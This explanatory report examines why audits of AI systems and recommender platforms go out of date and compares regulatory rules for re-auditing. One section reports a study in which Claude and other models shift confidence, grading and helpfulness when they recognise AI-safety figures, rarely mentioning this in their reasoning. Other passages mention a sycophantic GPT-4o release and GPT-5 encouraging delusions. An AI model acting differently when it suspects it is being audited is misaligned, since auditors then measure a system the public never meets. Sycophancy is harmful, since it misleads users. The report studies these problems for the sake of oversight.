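Kirgis and colleagues took their opening messages from SpiralBench, a public benchmark that had tested both models through the API in mid-August 2025, soon after GPT-5's release. They ran their own API tests in early October and compared their results with SpiralBench's for the same 14 openings.

GPT-4o's scores were roughly the same in both months, but GPT-5's reversed. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly the reverse. Both ratios come from an AI grader. Human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful.

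GPT-4o serves as a control. If Kimi K2 had begun playing the user differently, or the AI grader had become more lenient, GPT-4o's scores would probably have changed too. The change in GPT-5's scores therefore most likely came from what OpenAI was serving under that name.

That name was an alias that, according to OpenAI's documentation, pointed to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. Users could therefore expect the model behind it to change, unlike the supposedly fixed snapshots in which Facchini and Huang recorded changes. Anyone who cited the August result in October would have described GPT-5 as mostly encouraging delusions, although by then its API responses mostly discouraged them.

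Kirgis and colleagues conclude that work on benchmarking models for safety is "practically for naught" because the deployed system can differ the next day. Their data support a less pessimistic conclusion, since one of the two models hardly changed. They also did not repeat the website test, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT's users experienced the same reversal.

### Models that recognise the user

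Even on the same day and through the same interface, a model may treat an auditor differently from other people. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts a logged-in user's email address into the text the model reads. Other tools prompt for the user's name, and a model can also find a name in files it has permission to open.

In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published *user awareness in frontier models*, which tested what models do with this information. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used four groups of 70 people: invented ordinary Americans, well-known people in AI (many of them safety researchers), celebrities from other fields, and invented people with the same employers as the AI figures. They gave Claude each person's email address, name and job, then set it the same tasks each time. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance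 of solving hard problems, grade other answers and respond to requests that might be harmful.

With well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said than it was with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a problem. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. On the borderline requests, it reasoned before answering 10 percentage points more often but refused outright about as often. Confidence and grades also fell with invented employees of the same organisations, but by less, so Claude was reacting to both the name and the employer.

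These averages would barely affect most audits, but the effects for particular people were larger. When the user was named as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat the borderline requests as suspicious, and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. When the user was named as the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat the requests as suspicious and gave substantive help 13 points less often. Zhong and colleagues stress that this reflects what the model learned about a name and is not evidence about the person or their wishes.

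Chance usually accounts for some of the largest shift among 280 people. But when the researchers repeated the confidence test for Askell with Claude's reasoning switched off, the drop was still about 5 points. They then tested Askell's name on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, significantly in 16, and no model shifted significantly the other way. The suspicion figure is less stable. It was 11 points with an email address Askell had published and 3.3 with one the researchers had constructed. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again produced most of the largest effects, but Askell ranked 45th.

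An auditor with a reputation in AI safety could therefore unintentionally measure a slightly different system from the one the public uses. Logging in as an ordinary customer for part of the audit would be an easy check. Reading the model's reasoning is less promising, because the latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in under 3% of their reasoning traces, even though their behaviour still shifted. Older models such as GLM-4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 64% and 30% of theirs.

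The study measured stated confidence, grades and single replies, not performance on important tasks. After a pilot, the researchers kept the tasks that showed an effect and dropped several that did not, so the results do not show how often a model's behaviour depends on who is asking. The dropped tasks tended to have clearer right answers. In grading, three of four detailed marking schemes removed the difference, which suggests auditors can reduce the problem by leaving the model less room for judgement.

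In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that testers need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, objected that sampling random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Real conversations are better evidence of how a system treats its current users, while constructed tests are better for rare requests that may not have come up yet.

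Ordinary differences between users can also affect how well a model performs. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara varied the user's English proficiency, education and country of origin and examined three models' accuracy, truthfulness and refusals. They found that underperformance disproportionately affected vulnerable users. An accuracy score from questions in fluent English may not describe the answers that a less fluent user receives from the same model.

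### Repeating an audit of TikTok

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos to show each user. Its results depend on the algorithm, recent uploads and user behavior, and all three change together. An auditor who returns after a few years finds different videos on the platform and possibly a different algorithm.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier studies of TikTok's For You page, mainly one by Boeker and Urman from 2022. Both teams used sock puppets, which are programs that act as users. In January and February 2025, the new team ran pairs of fresh accounts through TikTok's website. In most tests, one account only watched videos, while the other also liked some of them, followed their creators or watched some for longer. In another test, the accounts differed only in their apparent country. Each account went through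 250 videos in each of four sessions, held about a day apart, which gave TikTok time to adapt.

To compare two videos, the researchers used the Jaccard similarity of their hashtags,

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of hashtags the videos share divided by the number of different hashtags on either. Two videos that share 2 hashtags out of 10 score 20%. The similarity of two feeds is the average over all pairs of videos, one from each. The researchers also used a looser measure that counts two videos as fully similar if any hashtag matches, even partly, as "cat" matches "cutecat."

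| | Earlier audits | 2025 re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between feeds of accounts that behave identically | 35% | about 10% |
| Strongest signal of a user's interests | Following a creator | Watching |
| Effect of watching for longer | Little extra beyond 75% of the video | Strong when the account played a video four times |
| Videos that match the account's interests | 30–50% | 36% by topic, 6% by creator |

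The baseline matters because auditors detect personalisation by comparing two feeds. If identical accounts already see different videos, it is harder to attribute a difference between a cooking fan's feed and other users' feeds to the interest in cooking. An auditor who used the old 35% baseline in 2025 would have mistaken random variation for personalisation.

Watching is also harder to avoid than following. A user has to choose to follow a creator but may linger on an extreme video out of shock, and Mosnar and colleagues point out that lingering alone could lead to more such videos.

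One result that held up reasonably well was the share of videos that matched an account's topics. It was 36%, at the lower end of the earlier range. The re-audit also found that a user's location strongly affects recommendations.

The repeat took roughly nine person-months over five months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, such as the description of the database, and the link to another study's code no longer worked. TikTok had added livestreams, which made up about one in 20 items, and advertisements, about one in four. It changed the structure of its web pages several times during the work. The original accounts had looked for videos of a sporting event that was long over, so the team had to choose new interests. TikTok banned five of the new accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers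 gave up.

### A new algorithm, new videos or a new method?

The differences in the table could come from changes in TikTok's algorithm (*A*), the available content (*C*), the behaviour of the platform's users (*U*) or the auditor's method (*M*). The earlier result is *M*₁(*A*₁, *C*₁, *U*₁) and the later one is *M*₂(*A*₂, *C*₂, *U*₂). An outside auditor sees both results but cannot isolate *A*, because that would require running the new algorithm on the old videos. The data therefore can't establish that TikTok rewrote its algorithm.

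A larger supply of popular videos might be enough to make feeds less alike. If an algorithm filled every new user's feed with 250 videos drawn at random from a pool of *N*, any two feeds would share 250/*N* of their videos on average. The overlap would be 35% with a pool of 714 videos and 10% with a pool of 2,500, so making the pool three and a half times as large would cause that drop without any change to the algorithm. This example counts shared videos instead of shared hashtags, but extra variety could lower either measure. Boeker and Urman did not release the videos their accounts encountered, so nobody can check how varied the supply was at the time.

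The size of the fall is also uncertain. Mosnar and colleagues' figure of about 10% comes from two accounts that ran at the same time. Other control accounts with the same settings averaged 11%, with individual pairs between 2% and 28%. But in their location test, the similarity among control accounts in the United States was 25% to 38%, a range that includes the old 35%. These figures are hard to reconcile, but they show at least that the baseline varies a great deal within one audit.

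The choice of measure can change an audit's conclusion. In the location test, the Jaccard similarity between accounts in different countries was about a tenth of that between control accounts. The contrast was much smaller on the looser measure, at about 65% for accounts in different countries and 80–90% for control accounts. An auditor who used one measure in 2021 and the other in 2025 could report a large change on a platform that had not changed.

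The finding that watching had become the strongest signal rests on small differences. Between the first and last 125 videos, feeds became 1 to 2 points less similar to the control feeds for accounts that watched some videos for longer, and 1.5 points more similar for accounts that followed creators. The popularity of the recommended videos showed a different pattern. Popularity should fall as recommendations become more specialised, but it fell by 2% for accounts that watched random videos for longer, compared with 38% for their controls.

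There is also a simpler explanation for why following mattered less, which is that TikTok may have ignored likes and follows made on its website. After the audit, the researchers requested the accounts' data from TikTok under EU data protection law. The watching history matched their records almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for real people who used only the website, whereas likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. If TikTok did ignore these signals from the website, the re-audit provides little evidence about the effect of following a creator in the app.

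In some of the earlier tests, accounts watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of the other videos, which would make the effect of watching look weaker than it was. The new team was right to correct this, but the correction accounts for part of the difference between the old and new results.

Regulation is another possible cause. The earlier studies predate the EU's Digital Services Act, which among other things requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, and TikTok may have changed its recommendations in response. Two snapshots three and a half years apart are nearly useless to a regulator who wants to know whether it did, because any of the possible causes could have taken effect in that time.

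Mosnar and colleagues want audits that run continuously, cover several platforms and imitate real users more closely. Frequent measurements would help separate the causes of a changed result, because a new algorithm can take effect overnight, while the stock of videos usually changes more slowly. Auditors could also run the old and new methods side by side for a few days to see how much of the difference in results comes from the method. They would have to save the recommended videos each time so that a later team could apply a new measure to old data.

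A parent or regulator who only wants to know what TikTok shows new users today can use the re-audit in place of the earlier findings, at least for the website, without separating the causes of the change. Someone who wants to credit or blame TikTok for the change does need to separate them.

### YouTube and Facebook

Several members of the same Slovak team had audited YouTube before. In studies led by Matus Tomlein in 2021 and Ivan Srba in 2023, sock puppets watched videos that promoted misinformation until YouTube recommended more of it, and then watched videos that debunked it. Mosnar and colleagues summarise the result as a strong tendency to enclose users in "filter bubbles," which users can reverse by deliberately switching to other content. The 2021 study also found no significant improvement since a similar 2020 audit in the overall amount of misinformation YouTube recommended. An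 old finding about a recommender system can thus remain roughly true, but this doesn't show that the algorithm stayed the same, because the total might not have changed if YouTube had improved its algorithm while people uploaded more misinformation.

A platform's temporary measures can affect a study, as they did at Facebook. Around the US presidential election of November 2020, academics working with Meta, Facebook's owner, randomly gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. Their 2023 paper in Science reported that these users saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Many readers could take this to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

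In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation in the algorithmic feed shown to the comparison group, so the experiment had partly compared the chronological feed with an emergency version of the algorithm.

Suppose, for example, that untrustworthy sources supply 4% of the posts in the ordinary algorithmic feed, 3% in the emergency version and 3.5% in the chronological feed. A perfectly run experiment during the emergency would find that the algorithm shows users less of this content than a chronological feed does. Once Facebook restored the ordinary settings, the algorithm would show them more. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the days of the study, but the algorithm running on those days may still be atypical. To apply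 the result to any other period, readers need to know which version of the algorithm was running on which dates.

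## When a new audit is due

The supermarket manager may lack the time or access to work out whether the March finding still describes the CV tool. A rule can instead set when an audit expires. With a fixed term, it expires on a set date, and with a change trigger, it expires when a stated event occurs, such as retraining or a new use. Continuous auditing replaces the single report with software that repeats the measurements and updates the verdict.

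To compare them, take the audit of real applicants in which the tool selected 50% of men and 42% of women, an impact ratio of 0.84. Suppose the auditor finished on 13 March 2026, and the software company replaced the model inside the tool on 13 June.

### Fixed terms

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that makes or substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions. Under the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, an employer must stop using such a tool once its latest bias audit is more than a year old. The audit must give selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Employers must publish a summary of the audit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law requires no particular action whatever the result, though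 other laws against discrimination still apply.

A fixed term is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check the date, and nobody has to argue about how much a tool has changed. A yearly audit of real decisions can also detect unannounced changes, such as an update to the tool or an increase in applicants who use chatbots.

But the expiry date does not depend on whether the system changes. Neither the rule nor the department's answers mention a tool that changes after its audit. A lawyer could argue that a tool with a new model is a different, unaudited tool, but the rule contains no test for this. The employer can therefore probably rely on the March audit until March 2027, nine months after the audited model was replaced.

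Even a tiny change can matter in that time. In one of the city's worked examples, the tool selects 95 of 226 Black men and 215 of 412 White men, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.806. If it had selected one fewer Black man, the ratio would have been 0.797, below the four-fifths rule of thumb.

A shorter term helps, at a price. Suppose again that each tool changes materially at random times, once every eight months on average. If auditors return every *T* months, the latest audit describes the version in use for an average share of the time equal to

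(1 − e^(−*T*/8)) / (*T*/8).

That is 52% with yearly audits, 70% with half-yearly audits and 83% with quarterly ones.

A new audit can also be out of date when it is published. Auditors under Local Law 144 normally use records of the tool's past decisions, and the law does not fix the period these must cover. Suppose the software company replaced the model nine months after the first audit, and the new model selects 53% of men and 39% of women, a ratio of 0.74. If the next auditor pools records from the twelve months since the first audit, with the same number of applicants each month, the rates are 50.75% and 41.25%, a ratio of 0.81. The tool seems to pass, although the version in use would fail. The auditor could solve this by splitting the records at the date of the replacement, but would need to be told that date.

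The one-year rule also lets an employer using a tool for the first time rely on an audit built entirely from other employers' records, even if those records concern a different type of job. A New York hospital could start using the CV tool based on the supermarket's audit.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an assurance standard that grew out of financial auditing. Its techniques include inspecting documents, watching procedures, questioning staff and repeating a procedure to see whether it works as described. These techniques can show that a control exists and works on the day of the check. In bookkeeping,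 a control that works today will work tomorrow unless someone changes it, but a recommender system can start behaving differently while every documented control stays in place.

Platforms' own explanations are also weak evidence. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. They want auditors to simulate users and record what the algorithm does. One of the four, Ivan Srba, led a sock-puppet audit of YouTube, so they are recommending a method they practise themselves. Their criticism is largely about method, and more frequent audits would not address it, because checking documents four times a year instead of once would still not test the recommendations.

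In addition to its yearly schedule, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess risks before they launch functions that are likely to have a critical impact on those risks. However, the platform carries out this assessment itself and judges what is critical.

The EU's 2024 AI Act allows much longer terms. A certificate from an outside assessment body can last up to five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and up to four for other high-risk uses. Suppliers of hiring tools can assess their own products instead of getting a certificate. These self-assessments have no expiry date, so the Act's protection against out-of-date findings depends heavily on its requirement to reassess a system after a substantial change.

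### Change triggers

The AI Act calls the software company the tool's provider and the supermarket chain its deployer. The provider must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification." Article 3 defines this as a change after the system goes on sale or into use that was "not foreseen or planned" in the first assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

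When audits are triggered by changes, a tool can go three years without a new one if it stays the same, but it needs one immediately if its supplier rebuilds it, even if that happens next week. Deciding which changes should trigger an audit is difficult.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through a case much like the supermarket's. A retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

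- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies.
- It regularly retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects accuracy.

Moving the cut-off can change the result of a bias audit even when the model, data and code stay the same. Suppose men's and women's scores each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the women's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. A cut-off that selects 50% of men then selects 42% of women, as in the March audit. If the chain raises the cut-off until only 10% of men pass, about 6.9% of women do, and the ratio of women's to men's selection rates falls from 0.84 to 0.69. If it lowers the cut-off until 80% of men pass, the ratio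 rises to 0.92.

According to Schnurr, whether the vendor's new model counts depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update or the exception for continuous learning covers it. The exception seems a poor fit because the vendor is replacing the old model rather than letting it learn. That leaves whether the first assessment anticipated the update, which depends on a plan the vendor writes. Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw the first assessment. A vendor might write that it will adopt better language models as they appear, then treat every later replacement as planned. A plan would restrain the vendor more if it included a test, such as running each new model on 10,000 past applications and requiring an impact ratio above 0.80.

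The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects such detail from makers of medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under the agency's 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, considers this the closest that regulation in any sector comes to documents that carry their own expiry conditions. The FDA reviews the plan before the changes happen, whereas a hiring vendor in the EU approves its own plan.

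Even a good plan can miss effects on other systems. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. Suppose this moves 8 patients in 100 from the high-risk to the low-risk class. The ward system now waits longer before raising an alarm about them, although its own software hasn't changed since its audit. Neither provider has clearly made a substantial modification.

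The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use computation as a guide for general-purpose models. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification.

Few fine-tuners will come near that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. One pass through 1,035 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 5 × 10¹⁶, almost five million times less. Yet 1,035 loan decisions were enough to produce the credit model that never refused to break fair-lending rules. Computation is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes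 a model's behavior.

The threshold applies only to duties for the general-purpose model. A supermarket chain that fine-tunes its CV tool could stay far below the threshold and still become the tool's provider if the fine-tuning amounts to a substantial modification. Schnurr sees a further gap where staff use an ordinary chatbot to summarise or compare CVs. No one assessed the chatbot for hiring, so there is no earlier assessment to measure a change against.

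California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the general approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify what they claim. This approach makes sense where companies have most of the expertise, but it also lets a developer publish fewer reports by setting a high threshold for substantial modification.

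### A model replaced after three months

The table shows what each rule would require after the replacement on 13 June. The AI Act's duties for hiring tools do not apply yet, so its row describes a replacement made after those duties take effect.

| Rule | What the replacement requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Probably nothing until March 2027 | The employer |
| Digital Services Act | Nothing, because a hiring tool is not a very large platform | No one |
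| AI Act, hiring tools | A new self-assessment, if the change is a substantial modification | The software company |
| AI Act, modified general-purpose models | Nothing, because replacing a model involves no training | No one |
| FDA plan, if the tool were a medical device | Possibly a new submission, if the change is outside the plan | The manufacturer, subject to FDA oversight |
| SB 53 | A transparency report on the new model, if it is large enough | The model's developer |

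None of these rules guarantees that anyone will measure the gap between men and women again before March 2027. SB 53 comes closest to requiring this automatically, but its reports are mainly about catastrophic risks, and the developer may not know that its model screens CVs.

The AI Act was due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July amendment, postponed this to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Arthur Cox sets out. The amendment cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Tools already on the market by the new date are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to describe each update as small, or to put off improvements that would bring a tool under the Act.

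The software company knows that it has replaced the model, but the supermarket chain, which is responsible for the audit in New York, knows only if the company tells it. The city's rules do not make the software company responsible for the audit, so the chain would have to require notice in its contract. If the model's developer points an alias at a new version, the software company may not know about the change either. The AI Act deals with part of this problem. Instructions for a high-risk system must list the changes its provider determined in advance, and the provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information the suppliers will share.

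Applicants know the least. The chain's website shows the date of the latest audit and the date the chain began using the tool. Neither date changes when the model changes. An applicant can complain that an employer used a tool without an audit or a notice, but could not tell that the audit describes a model no longer in use.

### Continuous auditing

In January 2026 the European standards body ETSI published a specification for assessing AI systems without a break. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) is voluntary, and although it is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, the Act does not require its method. The process has six steps:

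1. The company collects the requirements that apply to its system, from laws, standards and its own policies.
2. It turns them into risks, metrics and thresholds in a file that software can read, and stakeholders approve the file.
3. Software gathers evidence, such as logs and test results, and calculates the metrics.
4. It compares the results with the thresholds.
5. It reports the findings, and the system's conformity status is issued, adjusted or withdrawn.
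6. The company corrects any failure, and the next cycle checks the correction.

A cycle can start on a planned date, after an update, or in response to a warning sign such as a drop in performance. Every deployment of a new model starts one. If the software company followed the specification, its tests would run on the new model in June, and it could learn of a worse ratio within hours instead of the following March. A certification body could also connect its own systems to the evidence, creating what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which is renewed or revoked automatically. If the model's developer offered such a service, the software company's checks could also automatically query the conformity status of the model inside its tool.

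The loop works only if its thresholds are well chosen. Suppose the software sends 10,000 fresh pairs of made-up applications to the CV tool every day and withdraws the tool's status if the measured gap between names exceeds 2.5 points. With a true gap of 2.0 points and a standard error of 0.25, the measured gap would exceed the limit on 2.3% of days, or about eight times a year, even if the tool had not changed. A limit of 3.0 points would reduce this to about one false alarm in 86 years, but would accept a larger gap. ETSI requires companies to justify their thresholds and describe the uncertainty in their measurements. Somebody has to decide beforehand which gap is acceptable, because the loop's measurements can't show that.

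Australia's financial regulator had criticised banks, insurers and pension funds for relying on one-off checks of AI models that change over time. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, agrees with the criticism but argues that monitoring cannot replace audits. Somebody has to evaluate the monitoring software too, and using a second, unaudited AI model as the monitor only moves the problem. Brown concludes that someone independent must at some point examine whether the metrics and thresholds mean what the company thinks they mean. Brown runs a firm that sells such examinations, but the specification supports the argument. It has stakeholders approve the measurement file once, and again only after "significant changes" to the system, its data or its requirements. Continuous auditing therefore also has a change trigger, and the same difficulty in deciding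 which changes are significant.

In June, the new model would have to pass the old tests, but whether anyone reconsidered those tests would depend on how significant the company thought the replacement was. A loop that measures only selection rates would miss a change in how the tool ranks the people it recommends. In the specification's own example, an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets must not reveal personal data, and the loop checks its outputs for names, email addresses and telephone numbers. If a new model stopped leaking data but began promising customers refunds they were not owed, those checks would show an improvement and would also miss the new problem.

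The company under assessment takes the lead in turning requirements into metrics. In the self-assessment version, it also reviews the results and records its own conformity status. If the company decides to accept a risk, that risk is not part of the assessment, so an outside auditor should ask for the list of accepted risks before looking at any measurements.

Continuous auditing is still the fastest of the three at detecting known problems. To find new problems, somebody has to look at complaints, incidents and unusual cases without a metric in mind, and add what they find to the tests.

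### Who has to show that a finding still holds

After a change, either the critics of a system have to show that its old audit no longer applies, or its supplier has to show that it still does. Aviation puts the burden on the supplier. Its standard DO-330 covers software tools used in developing and checking aircraft software, which must be qualified before engineers can rely on them. Zietsman, drawing on a guide by Pothon and colleagues, describes three cases:

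| What has changed since the tool qualified | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing: same version, requirements, records, level of qualification and working environment | Nothing |
| Only the working environment | Show that the new environment is equivalent and the tool's requirements still apply |
| The tool itself | Requalify it, after an analysis of which parts of the old qualification still hold |

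In the second case, Zietsman writes, "the default is invalidation." If the applicant provides no evidence, the old qualification lapses. The deciding factor is whether the change affects the link between the tool's output and the purpose of the certification, regardless of the change's apparent size.

By this standard, the supermarket's audit would not cover the hospital until someone had shown that the hospital's jobs and applicants were similar enough. The June replacement would be a change to the tool itself, so the software company would have to work out which findings depended on the old model and repeat the tests behind them.

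The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose the software company tests the new model on 1,000 fresh cases per group, as many as the March auditor used, and the gap between men and women appears to have grown by 1 point. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −5.2 to +7.2 points. If critics have to prove a change, the company can truthfully say that it found no significant difference. If the company has to prove that the gap has moved by less than 3 points, the same result is not enough. To have an 80% chance of proving this when the gap has not changed, it would need about 9,500 cases per group in each audit. A company that benefits from an inconclusive result has little reason to pay for a test that large, but putting the burden of proof on the company gives it one.

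Aviation's rule can't be applied to AI unchanged, though. It depends on the applicant knowing whether a tool is the same version, and customers of a hosted model often can't tell. Facchini's gpt-4.1 snapshot would have looked like the first case, an unchanged tool, even though its treatment of founders shifted. Zietsman also acknowledges that aviation's methods break down for AI systems because the methods rely on software behaving predictably, and proposes applying the requirements to documents such as system prompts. A small supplier might find a full proof of equivalence too expensive to produce for every update, and so delay a useful safety fix. Regulators could allow urgent fixes immediately and require the proof within a few weeks.

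An analysis of which findings a change affects is cheaper if the auditor has already done half of it. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework published in November, proposes a register in which each piece of evidence lists what would void it. An entry names the claim, the test behind it and the exact configuration tested, down to the prompts and data. It has a date for review, optionally a date on which it expires for good, and a list of the components on which it depends. The auditor rates each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. When something changes, the rating and the size of the change determine what happens to the evidence:

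| Size of change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until someone repeats the test, though it can support existing permission to operate until a deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again.

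For the CV tool, the finding about men and women depends critically on the model, so the June replacement would make it invalid. The finding that the software deletes rejected CVs after six months depends on the database and would remain valid. With the register, only the findings affected by a change need a retest. Auditors also have a reason to list dependencies, because an entry that lists none needs a retest after any change larger than a patch.

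Srivastava says that nobody has tested the register in practice and that the table contains illustrative defaults. Rating the size of a change could be as contentious as deciding what is "substantial." When Google redirected requests from gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, the names suggested a minor change, but a different model was answering. A silent update would not appear in the register at all, which is a good reason to make the expiry date compulsory. The software company would then have to retest after known changes, and the date would limit how long an unknown change could go unnoticed.

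Many small changes can also add up to a large one, and Srivastava notes that the register does not model this. The March ratio of 0.84 will stay above 0.80 as long as neither selection rate moves by more than 1.1 points. Suppose each patch raises the men's rate by 0.3 points and lowers the women's by 0.3. A reviewer who compares each version with the one before it will approve every patch, since 0.3 is well within the tolerance. After the fourth patch, the rates are 51.2% and 40.8%, and the ratio is just under 0.80. Srivastava suggests that organisations set a limit on cumulative change. To apply one, the reviewer would have to compare each new version with the version the auditor tested.

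## Auditing the developer instead of the model

An auditor can also examine how a company builds, tests and releases its models. The supermarket manager could ask how the software company decides that a new model is fit for the CV tool, and rely on the answer even after the model has been replaced several times.

The argument for doing this has two premises:

1. A company's practices change more slowly than its models.
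2. Good practices reliably produce acceptable models.

If both are true, a finding that a company has good practices also covers models it has not built yet.

Testing only the finished model also misses some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. For example, no test of a model can show whether the company monitors every place where its staff use it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants to do this kind of work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in the argument.

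### Do good practices produce acceptable models?

The second premise failed in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o update that had passed its standard evaluations, and then withdrew it. An auditor watching the release could have correctly reported that OpenAI ran its usual checks, even though the release was a bad one.

The auditor has to write down beforehand which practices count as good, then count how often releases made that way go wrong. If one bad release is enough to prove that the practices were bad, the premise that good practices produce good releases is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. For example, a defender could decide only after a sycophantic release that a process with no test for sycophancy was not a good process.

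The episode does support the weaker premise that good practices may limit how long a bad release lasts, even when they don't prevent it. OpenAI restored the old version in less than a week.

A process can also stay the same while its results get worse. Suppose a company's checks block 90% of unacceptable models and approve all acceptable ones. If 10% of the models it considers releasing are unacceptable, about 1.1% of the models it approves will be unacceptable. If 40% of the next generation are unacceptable, that figure rises to 6.3% with the same checks. If the new models also fail in unfamiliar ways and the checks block only half of the unacceptable ones, it rises to 25%.

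An auditor could also examine how a company responds when outsiders report a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 evaluation reports on leading AI models from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers classed 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it. Readers can't tell from the public record whether an old finding still applies, but an auditor with access to internal records could check.

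The second premise is most plausible when the practice includes measuring the audited property. Suppose the software company sends 10,000 fresh pairs of applications to every new model and rejects any model with a measured gap above 2.5 points. With the March test's standard error of 0.25, a model with a true gap of 3.0 points would pass only 2.3% of the time. If an auditor confirmed that the company always does this, the manager would have better evidence about the new model than the March figure, because the company repeats the measurement for each model. The practice audit therefore makes re-audits routine and doesn't replace them.

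Confirming "always" is hard because each release provides only one observation. If the company ran the test before all six of its last releases, its process could still be one that skips the test 39% of the time, since such a process would produce the same record about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading developers make a major release about every 110 days, so six take about a year and a half. The auditor also needs other evidence, such as software that blocks a release until the test has run.

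### How quickly do practices change?

Gomez and colleagues consider what an internal audit team that reports to the board should examine at a leading AI company. They compare three levels of audit and rate how quickly the assurance from each degrades.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Rate of degradation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, refusals, filters | High | Jailbreaks, prompting methods and model designs keep evolving |
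| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | Medium | These controls change more slowly than models |
| Governance | Who can approve, delay or stop a release | Low | Decision rights and escalation routes seldom change |

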